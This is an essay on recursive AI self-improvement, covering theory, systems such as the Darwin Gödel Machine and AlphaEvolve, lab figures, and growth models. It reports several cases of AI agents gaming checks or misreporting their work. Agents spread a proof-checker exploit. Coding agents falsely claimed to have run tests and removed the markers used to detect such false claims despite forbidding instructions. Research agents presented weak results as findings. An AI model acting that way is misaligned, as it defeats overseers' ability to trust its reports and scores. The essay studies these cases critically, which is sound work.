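Some improvements cannot be proved to be improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber isn't worried, because he thinks people could not do much with such an improvement either. This underrates people, who often rely on tests instead of proofs. The AlphaZero team supported their changes with matches, and engineers often adopt a design because it works in trials.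 Schmidhuber's own earlier programs kept the changes that had sped up their rewards and undid the others. More recent self-improving programs, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, also use tests instead of proofs. They can find improvements that nobody could prove, but they cannot guarantee that a change is an improvement.

The outcome also depends on the utility function that people supply at the start. The machine may replace this function only if the new one is better according to the old one, so it has no reason to correct a mistake in its original goal. AI agents that rely on tests have a similar weakness. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it turn a hard problem into a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although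 some agents tried to report it. The agents' scores went up even though they had not become better at mathematics.

To use a Gödel machine to treat disease, people would have to define health as a formal quantity and write axioms about how bodies respond to drugs. Nobody knows how to do either well. If the axioms were false, the machine could correctly derive a harmful rewrite of its own code from them.

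### What more computing power adds

Genewein and colleagues argue from the physical differences between computers and brains rather than from proofs. They list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow with more or faster computing power.

| Advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Speed of input and output | Current models can take in several books in seconds |
| Speed of thought | More computing power lets an AI think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once |
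| Memory | An AI can hold far more in mind than a person, and models have already memorised large parts of the internet |
| Independence from one computer | An AI can move to faster or more efficient hardware, perhaps without stopping |
| Exact copying | People can copy an AI along with everything it remembers, and can pause or restore the copies |
| Shared experience | Copies can learn from each other's recorded experience, or pool what they learn directly |

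These advantages over people are real, but narrow systems have most of them too. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate AlphaZero's practice games, and can copy the trained program exactly. So these advantages might help AI overtake people, but they don't by themselves separate general systems from narrow ones. They help a general system more, because when one copy learns a new skill, all the others can have it, whereas a human research institute has to train each new scientist for years.

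Fast communication may also have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues cite Lawrence's argument that people form deep, compact models of the world because they can exchange so little information at a time. A machine with much faster links might never need to form such models. AI seems to acquire some of these models from training on human writing, though it is unclear whether this is enough.

Genewein and colleagues describe three routes by which AI could improve AI, each with a counterpart in human history.

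- **Code and designs.** An AI could write better training methods, network designs or chip designs for its successors. The human counterpart is genetic evolution, but an AI can change code far faster than evolution changes genes.
- **Data.** An AI's proofs, tools and records of its reasoning can save later systems work, or become their training material. The human counterpart is culture, including textbooks and science. AlphaZero belongs here, because each version learns from games that earlier versions played, while the design stays fixed.
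- **Cooperation.** A group of AIs could divide up the work, specialise, and use the resources this frees to grow and specialise further. Einstein, they point out, could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to farm, hunt or gather his food.

Only the first route resembles the self-rewriting system that Good and Yudkowsky describe. But Genewein and colleagues think that human abilities rose in the recent past mostly because of culture and cooperation, while human genes changed slowly. If AI followed the same pattern, a system could improve greatly without changing its own code, and whether a system rewrites itself would matter less than Yudkowsky supposed.

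They don't claim to know where these routes lead. They write that recursive improvement might become explosive or might fizzle out, perhaps because people cannot produce reliable tests quickly enough. They also treat intelligence as a continuum, on which human-level AI and superintelligence are far apart. By their standard, a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time. A difference of degree that large could matter as much to medicine as any difference in kind.

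### The case for a difference of degree

Robin Hanson debated the question with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Hanson held that progress comes from very many small innovations across an entire economy. A project that improves its own tools still depends on others for most of what it uses, and its best ideas leak to rivals. He therefore expected many firms and machines to improve together, and thought one system was unlikely to pull far ahead.

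One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s, Engelbart wanted his research team to use its computer tools to build better tools, and to keep repeating the process. The team produced remarkable inventions but did not outpace the rest of the computer industry. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. The tools helped people write and share documents, but did not improve the human brains that still did the hard thinking. An AI could improve the part that does the thinking. Yudkowsky also pointed to the small biological difference between people and chimpanzees, which made people better at almost everything.

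The two men disagreed about whether intelligence consists mostly of a few deep principles, in which case one discovery could help with everything, or of a vast store of separate skills and facts that somebody has to collect one at a time. The recent history of AI gives Hanson some support. According to Genewein and colleagues, most of the gains in algorithmic efficiency have come from many small changes, with breakthroughs such as the transformer (the network design behind current language models) contributing less.

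But a single company could make many small changes. It could run a million copies of an AI researcher, each looking for small improvements and sharing what it finds. Hanson's economy of innovators could then exist inside one organisation. The company would still need chips, electricity and data from outside, so Hanson's point about dependence would still partly hold.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2019 that AI research could be automated without a general agent. He imagined a large collection of AI services, each with a limited job, such as preparing data, proposing a network design or testing a trained model. Together, these services could do AI research, and the results would improve the services. Some would specialise in building new services, so the collection could take on new tasks as people asked for them. The collection as a whole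 would be general and self-improving, though no single service would be.

The usual reply is that one general system would outdo a collection of specialists, because it can apply what it learns in one job to another and loses nothing in handovers. AI has developed partly in this direction since 2019. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation in today's groups of AI agents is often superficial, because the agents are frequently the same general model with different instructions. But companies do give these agents limited jobs and combine the results, much as Drexler expected. Even if the components turn out to be general, his argument shows that automated research does not logically require a single system that rewrites itself, and a medical researcher could benefit just as well from the collection.

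Thickstun's observation that people have long used AI models to help build the next ones supports the same conclusion. Genewein and colleagues give other examples of weak self-improvement loops that already exist, including programs that search for better network designs, tune the settings of training runs or help to design chips. A fully automatic system therefore looks like the end of a gradual process.

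That is a good reason to doubt that the change will be sudden, but even if automation rises gradually, the last step could speed up the work more than the earlier ones. If people do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, the whole project can go at most ten times as fast, however quick the AI is. That limit disappears once the AI does the last tenth as well, although experiments still take time.

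### A threshold of self-reference

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a precise boundary. They start from work by the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s how a machine could copy itself. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things have offspring at least as complex as their parents. Von Neumann concluded that there must be a critical level of complexity above which machines can build others at least as complex as themselves. Below that level, each generation is simpler than the last.

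His design had a builder that could follow any plan, a copier that could duplicate any plan, a controller, and a plan of all three. The builder makes a new machine from the plan, and the copier gives the new machine its own copy of the plan. A change to the plan can pass to later generations, much as a mutation does.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that self-improving AI needs a similar ability, which they call introspection. A system has it if it can simulate its own program for a limited number of steps. It could then evaluate the simulation, change its code and run the new version, which would do the same. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, guarantees that such programs exist. Zhang and colleagues also prove that such a program is equivalent to a Gödel machine if its methods of evaluation and modification are suitably chosen.

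Their central claim, still a conjecture, is that a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if its first version has this introspective structure. They add that the structure alone would not make each version better, because improvement also depends on how the system evaluates its changes. If the conjecture is right, systems above the threshold differ in kind from those below it, and the difference has an exact definition.

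Zhang and colleagues judge that current language models have not crossed the threshold. Models can predict and monitor their own behaviour to some extent, but no evidence shows that they have complete access to their own workings. In Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, the gains stop after a few rounds. A 2024 study found that models without outside feedback fail to correct their own reasoning and often make it worse.

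A simpler explanation for these failures is that the models had no reliable way to tell a good answer from a bad one. AlphaZero has no model of its own program, yet it went from random moves to superhuman play because the rules of each game gave it a correct result every time. This would not count as recursive self-modification under the conjecture, since AlphaZero's method never changed. But its improvement suggests that current systems lack good feedback more than they lack knowledge of themselves.

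The formal results also apply to self-contained programs that can modify themselves completely, whereas an AI company's models help to build a separate successor. To do this, a model needs to understand the code and data that will produce the successor, both of which it can read and test. It may never need a complete description of itself, since people have improved models for years without fully understanding how any of them work.

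## What can today's self-improving systems do?

Existing systems can rewrite the code around a language model, find faster algorithms, and train a model almost as well as the best human competitors do. Each handles one part of AI development, while people choose the goal, write the test and decide much of the method. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* notes that no AI can yet design and build its own successor without a lot of human help.

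### Harness code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own harness. The system uses tests in place of Schmidhuber's proofs. It starts with an archive of one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each cycle has four steps.

1. The search program picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some.
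2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding problems and proposes one new feature. It then writes that feature into its own code, which produces a child.
3. The child attempts ten coding problems. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on the main benchmark the most promising children go on to a larger set.
4. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

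For example, the first agent could only view or replace whole files. A descendant gained a tool that shows chosen lines and replaces specific text. Another change made agents attempt a problem several times and had a model pick the best attempt.

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The new harness also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the search had never used. With that model, the first agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. This suggests that the search had found ways to work on code that are useful with more than one model.

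Keeping weak agents helped the machine improve. Twice in the best agent's lineage, a child scored worse than its parent, but its descendants went on to beat every earlier agent. A version of the machine that kept only its latest agent did worse, because one bad change made all later progress harder.

A run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000 in model fees. The language model that made the changes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same, as did the benchmarks and the rules for choosing parents and keeping children. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model to future work because it takes so much computing power.

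The machine's agents sometimes claimed to have run tests that they had never run, so the researchers gave the machine the task of reducing such false claims. Sakana AI, a company that took part in the project, reported that this worked in many cases. In others, the machine raised its score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false claims, although its instructions forbade this.

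It is less clear whether the machine got better at improving itself or only better at coding. Zhang and colleagues assume that a better coder is also better at improving itself, because changing its own code is a coding task. They also found that the gains soon tapered off when the first agent made all the changes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, argue that such a comparison is not enough to show that the improver got better. They want a swap test, in which an early and a late version of the improver get the same starting agent and budget, and a tester compares the agents they produce.

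Few studies run such tests. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies and found 26 that claimed a better improver, but only four of these compared an earlier and a later improver in this way. Of the 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, only 22 per cent reran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results, so some of the reported gains may be luck. There is good evidence that these loops produce better agents, but very little that they produce better improvers, which is what recursion requires.

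Some newer systems can change parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine left fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) combines the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the changes into one program, which can rewrite both. *FreeEvolve* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) lets the system decide what to test, which candidates to pursue and when to stop. The system follows written instructions, which a second loop improves. Freshly built agents scored 6.9 points higher with the improved instructions than with the original ones. This comparison is closer to a swap test than most of the evidence. *Evo²* (2026) changes the harness and the model's weights together. It uses the record of which edits worked to train the model that proposes the next ones.

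*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates a parent agent by how well its descendants perform. An agent with a mediocre score of its own may still be worth developing if its descendants do well.

But a simpler method can often match these systems. *Dalek* (2026) cites a study in which automatic changes to a harness did not consistently beat giving the original agent more computation per problem, with the same total budget for both. Results also depend heavily on the underlying model. When an earlier program called STOP repeatedly rewrote its own improver, its average results rose with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models.

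### Algorithms and chips

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) improves other programs, including some that AI development depends on. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as a form of artificial evolution. The system keeps a population of programs, and a language model alters some of the better ones. An evaluator, usually a program that the user supplies, then scores the results to determine which ones stay in the population.

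*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists several uses of AlphaEvolve, including data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that takes up most of a neural network's computing time. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, it reported that a new scheduling rule recovered on average 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing power. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important piece of matrix code by 23 per cent, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent, and it simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future chip.

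For a company of Google's size, 0.7 per cent is a great deal of computing power. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so Gemini had helped to speed up the training of its own successors. But a large gain in one part of the training became a small gain overall. Making the matrix code 23 per cent faster saved only 1 per cent of the training time, so that code can have accounted for only about a twentieth of the total.

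People still do a lot of the work. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer has to provide the instructions, a starting program and the evaluator. Writing a good evaluator can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding the scoring rules and unstated constraints that would steer it to valid solutions. The speed of code is much easier to score, because a computer can time the new code and check that its output is still correct.

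### Model weights

A model can help change its own weights by writing its own training data. Suppose it attempts 1,000 mathematics problems, and a checker compares its final answers with the known ones. If 300 are right, the model trains on those 300 worked solutions and might solve 400 problems the next time. In this simple form, the method needs known answers, and the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Chen and colleagues also cite research in which repeated training on a model's own output made the output less varied or reduced performance.

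*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that changes the training procedure as well as the data. The team used it at Amazon to improve a model with 30 billion weights for a public competition in solving logic puzzles. They did this through post-training, the stage in which developers improve the skills of a model that has already learned from a huge body of text.

In each round, eight AI workers start with the same human-checked training set-up. One worker repeats the standard training to measure random variation, while the others each explore a different kind of change, such as a new mix of data. They write the code, run the training and report the results. Another agent summarises the reports, and a managing agent writes the search policy for the next round. The workers remember nothing from earlier rounds, and the managing agent cannot change its own basic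 rules.

The Amazon team had first tried specialised agents that handed work to each other, much as a human research team would. This failed because each agent built on the unfinished work of others, and nobody could tell which change had caused a gain.

The system ran for four rounds over several weeks, with these results:

| Round | Score on the system's internal test | Score on the competition's public leaderboard |
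|---|---|---|
| Starting set-up | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system came eighth out of about 4,000. In the third round, the workers greatly improved the internal score, especially by training the model on one weak type of puzzle, but the competition score barely changed. The managing agent then told the workers to accept a lower internal score if the competition score went up.

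Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system had noticed that its own measure was misleading. Human researchers routinely notice such things, but AI agents often stick with the same strategy. In a study that Turing Post describes, agents training models tried a different strategy in only about 2 per cent of cases. Memory, extra skills and feedback helped them carry out their chosen strategy better, but did not make them reconsider it.

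The competition result is impressive but not fully independent. The system used the public leaderboard after each round to choose what to try next, whereas a strict test would use puzzles that had not influenced any choice. The last gain was also just one point, in a single campaign that nobody has repeated. The improved model did not do the research for the next round, so the system was improving a different model, not itself. The team has since run the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights, but had no human results to compare with.

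EvoTrainer can also revise the tools it uses to diagnose a training run. *EvoTrainer* (2026) reports that the system beat a training procedure designed by human engineers by 4.39 points on a coding task.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much AI helps to build AI. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company's engineers merged into its production systems. Business Standard reports that the share was in the low single digits before February 2025, and that engineers now merge about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much.

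Anthropic concedes that these figures probably overstate the real gain. Some of the extra code may be of little use. Der Spiegel (2026) says that Anthropic's developers have to read the code line by line, because the model too often invents something that does not work. Yang, a critic quoted in the magazine, adds that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

The quality of the work has improved too. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Anthropic had a language model sort coding problems by difficulty. Claude Code solved fewer than 80 per cent of the trivial ones in September 2025 and about 90 per cent by May 2026. That is a useful gain, but a failure rate of about one in ten is still high for trivial problems.

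Anthropic also reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. People still choose what to study, both in that work and with OpenAI's "research intern", and neither description shows how much faster the research goes. A company could hand over a quarter of its tasks and gain little speed if those tasks were the easy ones.

OpenAI's spending at least shows that its researchers find the tools useful. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced a company chart of the median researcher's AI use. The cost of that use rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. He guesses that the steepest part of the rise began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

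All of these figures are self-reported. The companies choose the definitions and do the counting, and because they sell the models, they have a reason to prefer flattering measures. Even so, Anthropic describes full automation as a future development. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in November, the company expects that Claude "will be able to discover compute multipliers entirely by itself". A compute multiplier is an improvement that lets a developer train an equally good model with less computing power. A multiplier of four cuts the power needed to a quarter.

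### An independent test

In an Anthropic experiment, AI agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Business Standard reports that two human researchers made modest progress in about a week, while the agents came close to solving the problem in 800 hours of combined work. However, people had chosen the problem, and a program could score each attempt.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without such a score. They used the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 one of these questions, along with six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power for experiments and full web access. The agent had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original paper, after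 spending months on the same question, then reviewed the result.

They rejected both AI papers, with overall scores of two and one out of six. The agents did all the engineering without human help and proposed approaches much like those the original authors used. But they tested them on small datasets that they picked by hand or made up, then reported weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

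The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and no reviewer recommended acceptance. The human authors later made many of the same criticisms. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings, when they needed better experiments or a new approach. They also broke explicit instructions about paper length.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's harness, to check whether their own harness had caused the failures, and saw nearly all the same ones. Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. I doubt that this explains such low scores, because both sets of reviewers were confident and criticized basic research design. The result may already be out of date, because companies have since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues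 planned further tests with some of them.

This test and Anthropic's experiment together suggest that agents do well when a program can score each attempt, and badly when they have to judge for themselves whether they have answered the question. Programs can score attempts in much of AI research, so agents could automate a lot of it before they learn to judge open questions well.

### The five-level scale

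In September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions proposed a scale for such systems, in a paper called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes the levels as follows:

- At level 1, the AI carries out improvement procedures that people have designed.
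- At level 2, it chooses how to improve itself.
- At levels 3 and 4, it works out what new information or experience it needs, and adapts to changes after its release.
- At level 5, it keeps refining the methods that it uses to improve AI.

At every level, an improvement must last beyond a single task and pass to later systems, so a chatbot that corrects one of its answers does not qualify. The systems described above fit the scale roughly like this:

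| System | What it changes | What people fix | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms and circuit designs | The goal, the evaluator and the search method | 1 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own harness | The model, the benchmarks and the search rules | 2 |
| A-Evolve-Training | Another model's training, and its own search policy | The starting set-up, the competition and the managing agent's basic rules | 2, with a little of 5 |
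| FreeEvolve | Other agents, and its own search instructions | The goal, the evaluator, the data and the budget | 2, with a little of 5 |

These placements are debatable, because a system can have some of the abilities of a high level without those of the levels below it. FreeEvolve refines its own search method but uses only the data people give it. Developers may also apply the scale more generously. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) places its own system, which learns reusable skills for robots and similar agents, on the first three levels but does not claim the fifth.

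The paper behind the scale gives no date for reaching level 5. According to CNA, the authors expect a fairly clear path in software engineering but much greater difficulties in robotics and scientific discovery. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the paper describes a gradual handover of responsibility, so there may never be an obvious "last" model that humans built.

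### Bentley's objection

Peter Bentley rejected the strict form of self-improvement, telling Live Science that a system cannot improve itself recursively unless it can also improve its own training and hardware and test the result exhaustively in real-world settings. He also thinks that experiments such as A-Evolve-Training leave out the greater challenge of doing the research that a more powerful successor would need.

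Existing systems meet only part of this standard. A-Evolve-Training improved one stage of a model's training, and AlphaEvolve improved part of a chip, although people still had to make the chip. None of the systems above tests its successors exhaustively in the real world, and nobody has combined these abilities in one system. Developing a model also involves jobs that are hard to automate. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for an undigitised collection of scientific papers.

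Proponents can answer that no single system has to do everything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that recursive improvement can run through AI agents, people, testing programs and computers together, as long as each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for the next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise models the whole system of AI research and development, not just one agent. On this view, improvement can be recursive even if people run the chip factory, as long as better AI leads to better chips that are then used to improve AI.

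I think this answers Bentley's claim that recursion is impossible without control of training, hardware and testing, but the practical problem behind his claim remains. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that greater use of AI in research does not by itself show a sustained process of improvement. *Recursive Criticality* includes a delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting gain in research productivity, and the steps Bentley names are likely to lengthen that delay. An AI might design a better chip in a day, but it could not train its successor on that chip until a factory had made it.

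## Does self-improvement make AI progress speed up?

When AI helps to improve AI, progress accelerates only if each gain adds more to research than the next gain requires, because improvements usually get harder to find. Philosophers have argued about this balance in general terms, and economists have recently tried to measure it. An estimate from September 2026 suggests that AI's contribution is growing but is not yet large enough for progress to accelerate, though the data are so poor that it could already be.

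### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's claim about an intelligence explosion into a step-by-step argument:

1. People will build a machine that is more intelligent than any person.
2. A machine that is more intelligent than its designer can design a better machine than its designer could. It can therefore build a successor more intelligent than itself, and the successor can do the same.
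3. After enough generations, one of these machines will be a superintelligence.

The argument assumes that nothing stops the machines from using their abilities. Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation or a decision to stop is more likely to prevent an intelligence explosion than a technical obstacle is.

It also assumes that the gains don't shrink, which is why he needs the proportionality thesis. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, it takes 49 generations to get a machine 100 times as intelligent as the original. But if the gains fall from 10 per cent to 5, then to 2.5, and keep halving, no machine will ever be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original.

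Chalmers accepts that the thesis may not hold forever. He needs it to hold only for one type of system, and for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. His evidence is that small differences in ability seem to have large effects. For example, Alan Turing was somewhat better at design than the average person, and he designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important.

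### The speed explosion

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, expected self-improving AI to arrive between 1991 and 2045 (*The time scale of artificial intelligence*, 1985). Chalmers credits the same essay with the argument for a "speed explosion", in which machines get faster but not necessarily cleverer.

Suppose engineers need two years to double the speed of computers, and AI programs as good as those engineers take over the work. After two years, the programs run on computers that are twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them only one year. The one after that takes six months. The total time is

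2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

which is enough for an infinite number of doublings. If S is computer speed and k is a constant, the simplest equations are:

- dS/dt = kS with human designers, so speed doubles at regular intervals (exponential growth)
- dS/dt = kS² with machine designers, so the intervals shrink and speed becomes infinite on a definite date (hyperbolic growth)

Chalmers concedes that the laws of physics would stop the process before computers became infinitely fast, but he sees no reason to think that human thought is near the physical limit. The assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work is more doubtful.

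### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence, but denies that anyone has given good reasons to expect a long period of accelerating growth afterwards.

Fast growth often stops. In 1960, researchers fitted the world's population to a hyperbolic curve that reached infinity in 2026. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but by 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad makes the same point about Turing, who worked at the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Turing's success also shows only that he was good at designing computers, since some of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent and still unable to design one.

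These are good criticisms of Chalmers's evidence, but they don't show that growth would stop before superintelligence. Thorstad's positive case depends mostly on diminishing returns. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014 only because research effort rose 18-fold. Rich countries raised their spending on farming research by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet the growth of crop yields slowed by 15 per cent. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would have the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem, not from the people working on it.

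Defenders of the explosion usually accept that ideas get harder to find, but reply that AI would also increase the amount of research, perhaps by more than enough to compensate. Bloom's own figures show how this could work. Chips doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, so each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more effort than the one before. If designers worked twice as fast after each doubling, as in the speed explosion, they could easily do the extra work. The infinite series of doublings would then take about four years and eight months, instead of four years.

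So diminishing returns of this size would barely delay an explosion. But the reply rests on the assumption that doubling the speed of computers doubles the amount of research, and Thorstad objects to that too. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein structure prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but few people would say that computers' intelligence grew as much.

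But this objection depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. A chess rating 400 points higher means about ten times better odds against the same opponent, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers likewise concedes that his own argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. Settling the question requires measuring how much more research a better AI gets done, which neither philosopher does.

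Thorstad's remaining objections concern bottlenecks and physical limits. New chips need materials, factories and electricity as well as designs, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers partly answers this by arguing that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. A more direct answer is that AI can also improve through better software, which doesn't require a new factory.

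### An explosion in software alone

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the case for a software-only explosion in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They imagine a company whose AI systems can do all its AI research but whose stock of chips stays the same. Better algorithms let these chips run more or smarter AI researchers, which then find better algorithms.

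Progress accelerates if doubling the research effort eventually more than doubles software efficiency. If efficiency less than doubles, each round adds fewer researchers than the next round needs, and progress slows. Eth and Davidson examined past improvements in software and concluded that the feedback could well be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

Past progress is an imperfect guide because companies added researchers and computing power at the same time. Some of the progress attributed to extra researchers may have come from extra chips. If so, a company that added researchers but no chips would see less progress than the historical figures imply.

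### The feedback condition

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition for acceleration, which also applies when people still do part of the research. It starts with algorithmic efficiency, A, defined as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability. If a new method halves the computing power needed, A doubles. By one simple measure, the time needed to train a language model to the level of GPT-2, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

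The model has two feedback loops:

- **The self-feedback loop.** Past discoveries affect how easy it is to make new ones. They may provide useful tools, but they also use up the easiest ideas.
- **The loop through AI capability.** Higher A makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers to raise A further.

The strength of each loop is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in A changes the rate of discovery by s per cent through the self-feedback loop. It also makes AI q per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent of extra capability raises the rate of discovery by p per cent. The total elasticity is

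E = s + p × q.

Progress accelerates by itself when E is greater than 1. Suppose A rises by 10 per cent. If the amount researchers add to A each year also rises by 10 per cent, A keeps growing at the same percentage rate. That rate increases only if the yearly addition rises by more than 10 per cent. In symbols, the rate is proportional to A^(E−1).

The table shows what happens when A grows tenfold while the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. The three cases differ only in p, with s and q both set to 0.5.

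| Rise in the rate of discovery from 1% more capability (p) | E | Growth rate of A after a tenfold rise | If A first grew by 20% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.6 | 0.40 times the old rate | 8% a month |
| 1% | 1 | The same | 20% a month |
| 1.8% | 1.4 | 2.5 times the old rate | 50% a month |

Small differences in E soon produce large differences in A. Suppose A initially triples each year, which is close to some estimates of its recent growth. Over ten years, A grows about 68-fold if E stays at 0.6 and 59,000-fold if E stays at 1. If E stays at 1.4, A becomes infinite after about two years and three months.

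The speed explosion has an E of 2 because it assumes that returns don't diminish (s = 1) and that machines running twice as fast do twice as much research (p × q = 1). With Bloom's figures for chips, s falls to about 0.8 and E to 1.8, which is still well above the threshold. The assumption about how much research a better machine does is therefore the weaker one.

E is unlikely to stay constant. For example, if a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, further work can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a time until AI has used up the improvements it can find easily.

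They also distinguish skill at AI research from the broader capability that the economy needs, because the condition above concerns only research skill.

### Has AI research passed the threshold?

To apply the condition to real data, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They then need three quantities.

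| Quantity | Their estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research: how fast A grows compared with research effort | 1 | A has roughly tripled each year, as have the number of staff and the supply of chips |
| Effect of A on capability | About 15 ECI points when A grows tenfold | The relation between models' scores and the computing power used to train them |
| Effect of one more ECI point on research productivity | Unknown | Almost none |

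Tripling A adds about seven ECI points. In the past, companies had to triple their research effort each year to keep A tripling. For AI to maintain that pace without extra people or chips, each seven-point gain must therefore make research about three times as productive, or roughly 15 per cent more productive per point. If each point raised productivity by more than that, progress would accelerate.

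Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. So under this model, Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point. The estimate starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, and the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. By spring 2026, Anthropic engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the fourfold gain compounds at about 9 per cent per point.

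Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation. The engineers' estimate is very likely too high and concerns a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. In a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If the true figure is a doubling, the gain per point is only about 4 per cent.

Engineers' work is also only part of research. By one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models. If pay is the same share of the cost of research as a whole, even a fourfold gain for engineers would raise total research productivity by only about 3 per cent per point.

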